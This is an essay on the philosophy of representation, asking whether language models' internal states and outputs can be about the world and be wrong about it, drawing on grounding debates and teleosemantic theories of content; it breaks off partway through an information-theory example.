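# Whether language models can represent the world and misrepresent it: success conditions, function and norms

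## Representation, correctness and error: the question and the main argument

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on LLMs. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether the sentences these models produce, and the internal numerical states that lead to them, represent the world. The sentences and states may be about elections and uranium as a map is about a city, or people may merely read them that way. The dispute belongs to the theory of representation, which tries to explain how a physical thing, such as a pattern of firing neurons or a mark on paper, can be about something else and be wrong about it.

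In October 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reported a test in which The Washington Post had six popular chatbots write voter guides for addresses in every US county. For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT listed a race for a US Senate seat that was not on the ballot that year. The answer was false, but it is less obvious what made it false. False answers are not always improbable strings of words, or ones that well-informed readers would call false. The Post found that chatbots often went wrong because they cited websites that were themselves wrong. If that happened in the Missouri case, the answer was fairly probable given what the chatbot had just taken in, and a voter who had read the same websites would have accepted it, even though there was no such race.

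So if the answer is an error, that is because it doesn't match Missouri's ballot. A sceptic can accept this but reply that the standard comes entirely from readers, because English speakers take those words as a claim about Missouri and nothing in the model does. The question is whether the sceptic is right, or whether something about the model itself makes its states and outputs correct or incorrect depending on how the world is.

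### Content, correctness and vehicles

Suppose a thermometer reads 20 degrees in a room that is at 15. The *content* of the reading, or what it represents as true, is that the room is at 20 degrees. The *vehicle*, the physical state that carries this content, is the height of the liquid in the tube. The reading's *correctness condition*, or how things must be for it to be accurate, is that the room really is at 20 degrees. This condition is not met, so the thermometer *misrepresents* the temperature. A stone in the same room also varies with the temperature, because it expands slightly as it warms, but its states can't be mistaken because they have no correctness conditions. Much of the argument about language models is over whether a model that produces a falsehood has false content, like the thermometer, or no content, like the stone.

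A language model has two sorts of vehicle: its internal states, which are patterns of numerical activation that arise while it processes text, and the sentences it outputs. An English sentence has a conventional meaning whoever or whatever produces it, but a pattern of activation doesn't, so any content it has must come from somewhere else. An internal state could also be accurate while the sentence that results from it is false.

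Meaning can also be distinguished by its source: it is *extrinsic* if it depends on an outside interpreter and *intrinsic* if it does not. Ants crossing a beach might leave tracks in the shape of an English sentence, an example adapted from *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023). A passer-by can read the tracks and even call them false, but all of their meaning comes from the passer-by. Intrinsic meaning can still depend on things outside the system. A person's thoughts about Paris presumably owe their content to Paris and to what other people have said about it, but they would be about Paris even if nobody interpreted them. The distinction is harder to draw for artefacts, including language models, because an artefact such as a thermometer owes its standard of correctness to the people who built it.

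### How a model learns, and four things it might answer to

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words such as "-ing". The model turns each token into a *vector*, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a position in a space with very many dimensions. Every occurrence of a token starts with the same vector. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens in the passage. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), attention allows the model to link "it" with "class" in the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy". After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, it selects a probable token, adds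 it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer transforms the vectors. The weights start out random. In *pre-training*, an algorithm runs the model over text that often contains trillions of words, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable in that context. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that lie close together. The training signal comes only from text, not from ballots or from people who point out mistakes.

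Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. *Post-training* turns it into a chatbot. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, then on human judgements about which of two replies is better (*preference tuning*), and often also on tasks whose results a program can check. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because a model learned by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The inference leaves out post-training, and the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Rejecting the inference leaves open whether models represent the world.

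There are at least four things that a model's states and outputs might be answerable to:

- The next token. A prediction succeeds if it favours the token that came next in the document at hand.
- The statistics of text. A prediction succeeds if its probabilities match how often various tokens follow in contexts of that kind. (If two continuations are equally common, a model that gives them even odds has the statistics right, whichever of them turns up in a particular document.)
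- Human belief. An answer succeeds if people, for instance the judges whom a developer employs, take it to be true.
- The facts. An answer succeeds if things are as it says.

If enough web pages list the phantom Senate race, the Missouri answer can meet the first three standards and fail only the fourth. Usually, though, an answer that meets one standard meets all four, because most of what people write about ballots is true and most readers know it. So we can't tell from a model's true answer which standard, if any, its internal states had to meet.

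### The dictionary, the octopus and the vectors

Doubts about whether computers can mean anything predate language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) discussed the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. People could interpret the symbols as standing for horses or chess pieces, but Harnad objected that this interpretation was "parasitic" on meanings in people's heads, as the meanings of symbols in a book are. The *symbol grounding problem* is to explain how the meaning of symbols could belong to the system itself.

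Harnad illustrated it with a dictionary. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone would pass from one meaningless string to another. This is very hard but not impossible, since cryptologists decipher ancient languages from text by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it was impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary, and he held that a purely symbolic program is in that position.

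In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) applied the worry to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will respond to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It can keep up small talk. But when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, and falls back on a phrase B often used, "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks A, who asks for help making a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller conclude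 that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning, and that any meaning A found in the earlier replies came from A's own interpretation.

The octopus thought experiment combines two claims. The first is a prediction that the octopus's behaviour will eventually give it away. Bender and Koller tested the bear emergency on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models answer such questions sensibly, and the prediction has not held up. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore drop it. In their retelling, the castaways may never notice the switch, and the octopus's messages still *seem* to have no meaning of their own. This second claim does not depend on how well the octopus performs, so better chatbots do not refute it.

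Bender and Koller's argument is also narrower than its reputation suggests, because it covers only systems trained purely to predict strings. They say it does not apply to a model trained further on reading-comprehension data, which specify how the meanings of texts are related. They also accept that unit tests in published computer code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, could give a learner partial grounding, provided that its developer equips it to identify and interpret them. Since commercial chatbots all go through post-training, the octopus thought experiment describes at most their base models.

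Coelho Mollo and Millière apply Harnad's question to vectors. Unlike the arbitrary symbols of classical programs, a model's vectors are shaped by patterns of language use. But that alone doesn't seem to connect them to the world, because a vector's position relates it only to other vectors. The *vector grounding problem* is to explain how such vectors could refer to things in the world without an interpreter giving them their meaning. One also cannot simply trace the meaning of an output back to a human author, as one can with a photocopy, because models mostly produce sentences that nobody has written before.

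### Five notions of grounding

"Grounding" has several uses in this literature. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, which one can illustrate with the word "dog".

| Notion | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about | "dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "dog" and a stored image of a dog |
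| Relational | a word and other words | "dog", "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | the interpretations of two speakers | two people making sure they mean the same by "dog" |
| Epistemic | a word and stored information | "dog" and a database of facts about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding solves the problem. A stored image of a dog is itself a representation, so linking a word to it leaves open what makes the image an image *of dogs*. If the image is of dogs because it resembles them, then that resemblance grounds the word, and resemblance is a relation to the world. The same problem arises for links to other words, to another speaker's interpretation or to a database. They allow an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license.

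This result is partly a matter of definition, since they define referential grounding as whatever makes representations "hook onto the world". It is useful because it rules out some solutions, including Harnad's 1990 proposal to ground elementary symbols in sensory representations. Attaching a camera or a robot body to a model does not by itself make its states about anything.

Harnad was not persuaded by the preprint. In a blog reply, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he agreed that grounding connects words with their referents, but took that connection to be the capacity to recognise and manipulate the referents. According to Harnad, many words don't need to be grounded this way, because about a thousand directly grounded words are enough to define the rest of a dictionary. But those thousand must be grounded in something other than words, and a text-only model has no such stock. One of Coelho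 Mollo and Millière's favourite comparisons is with enriched uranium, which most people can talk about because they learned of it from others, though they have never been near it. Harnad can accept the example and reply that these people already had a stock of grounded words when they learned about uranium.

The disagreement arises partly because the two sides ask different questions. Harnad asks what words mean *to* a model and says he does not know what "intrinsic meaning" is, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what a model's states are about. But the point about indirectness remains, and in a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case. They reply that these intermediaries still connect the model to the world, because the people who wrote the text had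 seen dogs and handled rope, and this experience shaped their writing. On this view the octopus has plenty of indirect contact with coconuts. Someone who holds this view must still show that the octopus's internal states are *supposed* to keep track of coconuts, and so can be wrong about them.

### The argument

Philosophers who try to explain representation in natural terms have largely agreed on two requirements, which Millière and Buckner set out for language models. An internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information. Researchers can test for both. To find out whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, they train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict this from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry the information. The researchers then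 erase or alter it, and if the model starts to produce the wrong verb forms, it was using that information.

A state can pass both tests and still be incapable of error. The tests show that it mediates between input and output, as many causes do, and a mere cause is neither right nor wrong. For error to be possible, something must determine what the state ought to carry information about. The most influential proposal is *teleosemantics*, a family of theories on which content depends on function. These theories allow for error because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) takes two conditions from them: the state must have a suitable causal-informational relation to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. One can state the resulting argument in five premises.

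1. To misrepresent something, a state or sentence must have a correctness condition that concerns it.
2. An internal state has a correctness condition concerning X if it bears a suitable relation to X and if evolution, learning or training kept it because that relation served success.
3. Text supplies the relation. People who perceive and act in the world write it, so states that a model learns from text can carry information about the world.
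4. Some training supplies the selection. It keeps certain states because their relation to the world, and not only to text, helps the model succeed.
5. Outputs that such states produce share their standing: they too are about the world and can be wrong about it.

It follows that some states and outputs of some language models can misrepresent the world.

The first premise only defines misrepresentation. The second introduces the theory and gives one sufficient condition, so someone who rejects it could still reach the conclusion by a different argument. Millière and Buckner review several philosophers who hold that a model's words refer because the model takes part in, or inherits from, a community of human speakers, regardless of what its internal states were selected for. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the third premise as the easy part, because relations that carry information are everywhere.

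The argument depends mostly on the fourth. Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case is a model that developers tune on the verdicts of judges who rank answers solely by how truthful they are. The tuning favours whatever internal states lead to truthful answers, and so, they argue, it gives those states the function of tracking the facts. But judges can reward only what they *believe* to be true. If the judges had read the same faulty websites as the chatbot, tuning would have strengthened the Missouri answer. It is therefore unclear whether such training selects for tracking the facts or for tracking the judges' opinions, since a true answer that the judges recognise as true is compatible with both. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that pre-training alone can sometimes provide this selection, but they call that claim more controversial and confine it to limited domains.

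The fifth premise has a gap. An output might inherit its content from the internal state behind it, but it also has the conventional meaning of an English sentence, and the two can differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that users could misinterpret a model if its states represented something other than what its words ordinarily convey. If the state behind the Missouri answer represented only that certain web pages list a Senate race, the state would be accurate even though the English sentence was false. Showing that the *model* misrepresented the ballot therefore requires knowing what the state was about.

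The conclusion does not require models to be reliable, since a state can have the function of tracking the facts and often fail at it. Nor does it require them to understand language, hold beliefs, have any conception of truth or be conscious. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. On the theories in question, these cells represent edges, and misrepresent them when an optical illusion sets them off, although nobody supposes that a single cell understands what an edge is. The argument is also compatible with much of Bender and Koller's position. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, and a model could have states about Missouri's ballot without intending to communicate anything.

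## Misrepresentation and biological function

The idea that a state's history can determine its correctness condition comes from work on animals and brains. The main argument for it is that present connections alone leave no room for error. The idea can seem odd at first, because whether a pattern of activity in someone's brain is about dogs seems as if it should depend on how it is connected to dogs now, not on what once helped that person's ancestors.

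### Why correlation leaves no room for error

On the simplest theory of content, a state means whatever causes it. If a certain pattern of brain activity occurs whenever a person sees a dog, it means "dog". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recount the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection to this theory. Suppose that in poor light a horse triggers the same pattern. The person has surely mistaken a horse for a dog. But on this theory the pattern means "dog or horse in poor light", since both cause it, and so it is accurate. The theory rules out every other mistake in the same way, because anything that triggers the state becomes part of what it means. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because the theory yields contents of the form "A or B" where we expected "A".

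It doesn't help to say that the state means whatever it correlates with best. Suppose that when the state occurs, a dog is present 90% of the time and a horse, but no dog, 5% of the time. "Dog or horse" then fits 95% of the occurrences and beats "dog". This is true in general, as Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out, because "A or B" can never be less probable than A:

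P(A or B | state) ≥ P(A | state)

Correlation also tends to pick out causes that are too close to the perceiver. The dog state probably correlates more reliably with a certain pattern of light on the retina than with dogs, but people see dogs rather than the pattern.

A more promising repair is to count only the causes that operate under good conditions. In daylight and at close range, only dogs trigger the dog state, so it means "dog". But we then need to define good conditions, and defining them as those in which only dogs trigger the state assumes that the state means "dog". We could instead define them as conditions in which the visual system is working as it should, in surroundings that suit it. That may well be right, but it is no longer a correlational theory, since it relies on what the visual system is *for*.

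Landau and Keren raise the problem because some claims about neural networks rest on correlation alone. According to one well-known hypothesis, large models trained on different data organise their internal states in similar ways because they are approximating the same reality. The evidence is that when one model encodes two inputs as similar, other models tend to do so too. Landau and Keren reply that two models could share this structure even if nothing determined what a given state means or when it would be wrong.

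### Functions that a thing can fail to perform

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, uses cases of malfunction to argue against theories on which a thing's function is whatever it does, or can do, within a larger system. A heart too diseased to pump is still supposed to pump, so it has failed to perform its function. Clouds help to keep the soil moist by producing rain, but a cloud that produces no rain has not failed at anything.

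Millikan explains the difference historically. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept animals alive long enough to pass on the genes for hearts. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's *selected-effect function*, the past effect of a trait that explains why the trait persisted or spread. Earlier hearts also made a thumping noise, but making noise is not the heart's function because it does not explain why hearts still exist.

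In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Shea gives two counterexamples. A small rock may stay in place on a river bed because it holds a larger rock in place above it, and a gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes near enough to fix it. Both the rock and the leak persist because of their effects, but neither has a function in the biologist's sense. Most later authors therefore require a process of selection, which favours some variants over others because of their effects. Many also give priority to recent selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of penguins, whose flippers no longer have the function of flight even though selection once favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for flying.

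A trait can have a selected-effect function that it rarely performs. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, for example, but fertilisation is still their function. Saying that hearts are "supposed to" pump only describes why hearts exist, and some philosophers deny that a standard of this kind could amount to a standard of truth. Others object that, on this account, a perfect duplicate of a heart assembled by accident would have no function.

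### From a function to a correctness condition

A heart can fail to perform its function without being false, so an account based on functions must also explain how states get correctness conditions. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains this for states that one mechanism, the *producer*, generates and another, the *consumer*, uses. Suppose that the consumer's function is to bring about some end E, and that it responds to a state R with behaviour B. Then R represents whatever condition ensures that B brings about E.

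Return to the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. In a simplified form, the derivation goes like this:

1. In our ancestors, each of these cells fired when the light from a particular place changed sharply along a line. Such changes often came from the edge of an object, though sometimes from a shadow.
2. Later stages of visual processing, the consumers, treated the firing as a boundary and combined many such signals into representations of whole objects. The animals relied on these to grasp branches and avoid rocks.
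3. Treating the firing as a boundary helped an animal to grasp a branch when there really was an edge at that place. When there was only a shadow, its hand closed on air.
4. Natural selection therefore preserved the cells because their firing coincided, often enough, with edges. Their function is to fire when there is an edge at that place.
5. So the firing is correct if there is an edge there, and incorrect if there isn't.

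The consumers' own job is to produce representations, which may make the second step look circular. Papineau answers that these representations get their content in the same way, from how still later mechanisms use them, and that the series ends in movement rather than in another representation.

The Kanizsa triangle is a drawing of three black discs at the corners of an imaginary triangle, each with a wedge missing on the side facing inwards. Most people see a bright white triangle lying on top of the discs, with edges that run across blank paper. Some of the cells that respond to real edges also respond to these. On the causal theory, the firing would mean "edge or Kanizsa figure", and there would be no illusion. On the functional theory, the firing is wrong, because detecting edges is why the cells exist and there is no edge there.

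Nothing in the viewer's brain has broken down. Shea accepts this consequence and holds that a state can misrepresent without any internal mechanism malfunctioning, if the surroundings are unlike those in which the mechanism proved useful.

### What the consumer needs

Millikan and Papineau both tie the content of a signal to its consumer. Papineau's main example is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Looking up is useful if there is an eagle, so the eagle call means that there is an eagle, whatever leads monkeys to produce it. Papineau imagines that the callers are so cautious that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. Selection could favour this, since a false alarm only makes the monkeys glance up, while a missed eagle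 may kill one of them. The call would still mean that there is an eagle, so most eagle calls would be false.

Millikan's theory adds that signals come in systems. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance, and the direction and length of its runs vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. The other bees fly off accordingly. For them to find food in the way that bees' ancestors found it, a general rule must hold between dances and nectar sites, and that rule determines what each dance means. A dance can therefore have a definite content, and be wrong, even if no bee has ever performed that exact dance before. Papineau makes the same point about the thought that old tables make good toothpicks, which he doubts anyone had entertained before he wrote it down. Without some such provision, selected-effect functions would be of little use for language models, whose outputs are mostly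 new. (Millikan also applies the theory to words and grammatical forms in public languages.)

The two theories differ over which of a consumer's many effects matters. For Millikan, content is the condition that explains how consumers of that kind did their job on the past occasions that led them to survive and multiply. Papineau looks for the consumer's *specific* function, the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. The heart's specific function is to pump, not to circulate oxygen, because the lungs also help to circulate oxygen and may be at fault if it isn't circulating.

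A common objection to both is that evolution favours usefulness, not truth. Papineau considers a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, believing that there is water in it. The stream has dried up, but the monkey happens on a pool halfway there. Although the false belief led to a drink by luck, Papineau denies that it performed its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to the presence of water in the stream. People who overrate their own social standing and are more enterprising as a result are a harder case, because their belief seems to be useful *because* it is false. Papineau replies that the belief has two functions, much as large earlobes might serve both hearing and cooling. It boosts self-esteem, which doesn't require it to be true, but it also guides action, which does. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 will be disappointed if the belief is false.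 This reply seems right, but it only works for states that have a second use for which truth matters. Papineau's account would give no such content to a state that selection favoured solely for its comforting effects.

### What the producer responds to

Fred Dretske and Karen Neander explain a state's content through the conditions that bring the state about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces Dretske's theory to a strict notion of information. A state *indicates* a condition if the condition is certain to hold given the state and suitable background circumstances. Indication can't be mistaken, because nothing can indicate a dog if there is no dog. But a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do so, as a faulty fuel gauge does. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

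He then found a problem case in certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets, which the earth's field pulls towards magnetic north and so downwards, into sediment that contains little oxygen. The bacteria can't live where there is much oxygen, so someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. This counts as a natural case of error only if the magnets have the function of indicating where oxygen is scarce. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have performed it perfectly. Selection favoured the magnets for indicating both, since they indicate low oxygen *by* indicating the field.

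Dretske's 1986 solution was to require learning. If an animal can be conditioned to recognise the same thing by any number of new cues, there is no fixed list of cues that its state might mean instead. The cues have in common the thing they are cues for, and the animal recruits the state to indicate that thing. Critics dispute whether this works. The requirement also implies that innate perceptual states have no definite content, and by 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general condition. He still held that learning is necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

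Neander's theory, which she developed most fully in 2013 and 2017, covers only sensory states and does not require learning. A sensory system has a *response function* if selection favoured it for going into a certain state in response to some feature. The state then represents that feature. If the visual system has the function of going into a state RED in response to red things, RED means that something red is present. If a colour illusion produces RED when nothing red is in view, RED misrepresents what is there.

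This alone does not solve Dretske's problem, because the visual system also responds to the light that red things reflect. Neander therefore adds a second clause. If selection favoured a system for responding to both a distant feature and a nearer one, the state represents the distant feature provided that responding to the nearer one was a means of responding to the distant one. The visual system, for example, responds to light in order to respond to surfaces.

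Neander's theory differs from the consumer theories most sharply over properties that the senses can't detect. Selection can favour only sensitivities that a system has. If an eye can't react to how nourishing something is, no state of the visual system can have the function of responding to nourishment, however much the animal's survival depends on it.

### What explains success at a task

Shea's theory does not divide a system into producers and consumers. Brains contain many parts that affect each other, and often no part is clearly the consumer of a given state. (The same is true of large neural networks.) Shea starts instead from what the whole system achieves. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions:

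- The system produces it robustly, that is, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- The outcome was stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback or by helping the organism to stay alive, or else someone designed the system to produce it.

Shea includes design for completeness but does not use it to explain where content ultimately comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content. On his account, a state represents a condition if it bears an *exploitable relation* to that condition, such as a correlation, and this relation directly explains how the system performs its task.

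Shea illustrates this with an imaginary machine that moves back and forth along a line. One internal quantity, r, correlates with the machine's position, and another, t, specifies where to stop. The machine computes the difference, δ = t − r, which controls its wheels, and it halts when δ reaches zero. At first t changes at random, so the machine wanders. When it reaches a charging point by chance, the charge fixes t at its current value. From then on the machine returns there from wherever it starts, and through this feedback reaching the charger has become a task function.

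Suppose the charger is at position 10. If r is accurate, the machine stops at 10 and recharges. If a fault makes r read 3 too high, δ reaches zero when the machine is at 7, and it stops short. We explain the success by saying that r correctly represented the machine's position, and the failure by saying that r misrepresented it. Before the machine had any history with the charger, stopping at 7 would not have been any more of a failure than stopping at 10.

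The word "directly" rules out causes that are too close to the internal state. An animal's internal state may correlate with a pattern on its retina, but this helps the animal catch prey only because the pattern correlates with prey. The state's correlation with the prey explains the catch directly. Some critics find Shea's requirements too weak, because a plant that closes its flowers in response to either cold or darkness would count, at least minimally, as producing a robust outcome, while one that responds to cold alone would not.

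### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers have used the frog as a test case for these theories. When a fly passes, a cell in the frog's visual system fires, and the frog's tongue darts to the corresponding place. The frog will also snap at a small dark pellet moving on the end of a wire. The theories differ on whether the cell has then misrepresented something.

| Theory | What is at that place, according to the frog's state | Is snapping at the pellet an error? |
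|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Papineau | A flying insect | Yes |
| Dretske (1986) | Nothing definite | No definite answer |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Shea | A fly or a flying nutritious object, without a fact as to which | Yes |

The entry for Dretske is extrapolated from the bacteria example, on the assumption that the frog's response is innate and relies on a fixed set of cues.

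Fodor thought that selection could not settle whether a frog's perceptual state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If all the flies in the frog's habitat are small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is, then a mechanism that catches one also catches the other, and selection seems unable to distinguish them. Shea replies that selection is a causal process. Frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was dark, even if everything nutritious was also dark.

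But catching a fly is only one of a series of useful effects. The fly fills the stomach, puts nutrients into the blood and eventually helps the frog to reproduce, so why doesn't the state mean "stomach filler" or "reproduction enhancer"? Papineau answers by appealing to the specific function of the prey-catching system. If the frog catches the fly but cannot swallow it, that system is not at fault, so its specific function is to catch flying insects.

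Millikan's theory faces the opposite worry, that the contents it assigns may be too detailed. Catching a fly did not help a frog if the fly carried a disease or a crow was nearby, so perhaps the frog's visual state means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". She replies that the visual system could have the function of tracking such a condition only if it was sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows, and it was not. This reply is plausible, but it gives the sensitivities of the producer, here the visual system, a larger role than her early statements of the theory suggest.

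Neander's answer is "something small, dark and moving", because the frog's eye can't react to nutritional value. She argues that this answer also fits the science better, since researchers who study vision in frogs and toads explain how the animals pick out prey by its visible features. Withrington argues similarly that theories based on benefit assign contents that don't match the ones ethologists ascribe to animals. The frog can still be wrong on Neander's account. If its thalamus, a part of the brain, is damaged, it may snap at an experimenter's hand, and its state then misrepresents the hand as small.

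Shea thinks this confuses how a toad detects prey with what the toad represents. We can ask how an animal detects the things it represents only if the features it responds to can differ from what it represents. The contents Neander assigns also explain failure poorly. In a place full of dark specks that aren't flies, a toad would do badly even though all its representations were true.

Intuitions about such cases can shift with small changes in the story. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures, the kimu, in which a mutation produces a liking for red. This liking leads them up the hills at dawn to see the sunrise, away from the predators in the valley, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from predators. Neander's theory implies that their state means "red", and the consumer theories imply that it means something like "no predators this way". Most people probably side with Neander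 at first. Papineau suggests that these people are imagining a richer visual system than the story describes. If the same state also helped the kimu to find apples and avoid blood, its content would have to suit all these uses, so it might well be "red" on his theory too.

Shea's more general reply is that explanatory practice needs no single answer. We have no reason to trust our intuitions about what a cell in a frog's eye represents. The test is whether the contents help to explain the frog's behaviour, and "fly" and "flying nutritious object" explain it equally well, because the frog does nothing that would distinguish them. A more complex system can have more specific contents. For example, many animals have an internal quantity that varies with how many things they see, and also to some extent with the total area those things cover. The animals use this quantity to choose between collections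 of many different kinds, and number, rather than area, explains their success across the whole range.

It seems unnecessary to decide whether the frog represents flies or flying food, because the pellet is an error either way. This does not settle the dispute with Neander, who holds that the pellet is not an error. One could say that the contents Neander assigns help explain how vision works, while those Shea assigns help explain why behaviour succeeds. Whether the frog is wrong about the pellet would then depend on what one wants to explain. For a language model, the corresponding choice is whether it represents the features of text to which it is sensitive or the facts, if any, that made its answers successful.

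### Why learning from feedback counts as selection

Language models did not evolve by natural selection, and Landau and Keren note that a theory that bases content on evolution alone will have trouble with such systems. If selected effects give a model's states their content, the selection must happen in training, so it matters a great deal whether learning is a kind of selection or only resembles it.

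Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Shea all allow functions that come from learning, because we explain learned behaviour in the same way as we explain the existence of hearts, by what earlier instances did. Shea describes an experiment in which a person earns points, later exchanged for money, by pressing the F key on seeing one image and the J key on seeing another. If the person begins by guessing, presses that earn points become more frequent and the others eventually stop. The person then presses F on seeing the first image because doing so earned points earlier. Papineau describes learning of this sort as the differential "reproduction" of behaviours and ways of thinking within a single life.

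The reward need not be biologically good for the learner. On Shea's theory, a rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres acquires a new task function, although the habit does nothing for its survival. Learning also does not have to start from a complete success. Near misses can shape behaviour, and so can unpleasant results, as when a rat in a tank of water learns the way to a hidden platform. Both points matter for language models because their training signals have no biological value and their early outputs, produced from random weights, are almost all bad.

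Some learning works differently. Infants learn to recognise individual faces partly because they are disposed to look at faces, and they may need no reward for it. The resulting ability still inherits a function from the learning mechanism, which evolved to keep track of people. When the mechanism is more general, the inherited function is less specific. Classical conditioning picks up statistical patterns of every kind, and Shea holds that an association learned through it at first has only the function of tracking something useful that goes with the pattern. The association gets a more specific function once it guides behaviour and feedback stabilises that behaviour. Pre-training a language model resembles both kinds of learning, because it extracts statistical patterns from text by correcting the model's errors.

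Even where selection clearly works through feedback, the source of the feedback limits what can be selected for. In another of Shea's examples, a child learns to clap because a parent smiles, and the function of the clapping is to make the parent smile. Suppose we extend the example so that the parent smiles only when the clapping keeps time with music. A state in the child that tracks the beat will then help to explain the smiles, and it can acquire the function of tracking the beat. But if the parent has a poor sense of rhythm, the child will learn to clap whenever the parent *thinks* the beat falls.

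## Information and structural correspondence: what ties a text-trained model to the world

In the clapping example, a state in the child could come to track the beat because the child could hear the music. Training can favour a relation between a state and a thing only if such a relation is available, and a language model in pre-training receives only text. The argument therefore depends on its third premise, that states a model learns from text can carry information about the world.

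The premise is easy to defend if "information" has its usual technical sense, but that sense does not settle what a state is about. Researchers have also found that the arrangement of a model's internal states mirrors the arrangement of colours, cities and dates. This finding is harder to interpret, because the arrangement of words in text mirrors it too.

### Learning about the world from what people write

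People write while they deal with the world. Someone who reports a flood has usually seen it or heard about it from someone who had, and would have written something else if there had been no flood. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a model trained on such writing as one more link in a chain of testimony. People also depend on such chains to learn about remote things such as enriched uranium, and they learn what a university or a democracy is largely in the same way.

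The arrangement of text carries information too. Stories tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and words for closely related things tend to appear close together. So a system that learned only which words appear together could still pick up something about how the things they refer to are arranged.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, identifies one obstacle to linking text to the world: people often discuss things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional. The word "coconut" is therefore poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. But text can carry information about coconuts in another way. Coconuts float, and this affects what people write about beaches and shipwrecks, including fictional ones. If coconuts sank, people would have written different things,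 so the body of text can depend on what coconuts are like even if most people who write the word have no coconut in view.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) raise a different objection in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They compare a person who reaches a claim about the world by consulting and interpreting reliable texts with one who prompts a model and interprets its output. People also have direct experience of the world, which has no counterpart in the model's route. They conclude that a model finds patterns in how people describe the world, not in the world itself. It learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, not that Paris is the capital of France. They accept that the statistics of text mirror the structure of the world and that a model can exploit this, but they reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that any resulting tracking of the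 world is parasitic on the experience of human authors.

### How much information reaches the model

A simple model of the chain helps to separate the parts of this dispute. Let W be a fact about the world, T the text that people write about it, and M an internal state of the language model. If the fact can affect the state only by way of the text, the chain is

W → T → M

The standard measure of how much one variable tells us about another is *mutual information*, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as

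I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X), the entropy of X, is the average uncertainty about X, measured in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. According to the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, every chain of this form satisfies

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;T)

Training can lose information about the world that the text contained, but it can't add any.

Suppose that half the towns in a country have a railway station. For each town there is one document about this, which is right 90% of the time, and the model stores the document's answer correctly 90% of the time. (Errors are independent of each other and equally common for towns with and without stations.)

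1. Without any evidence, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given town has a station.
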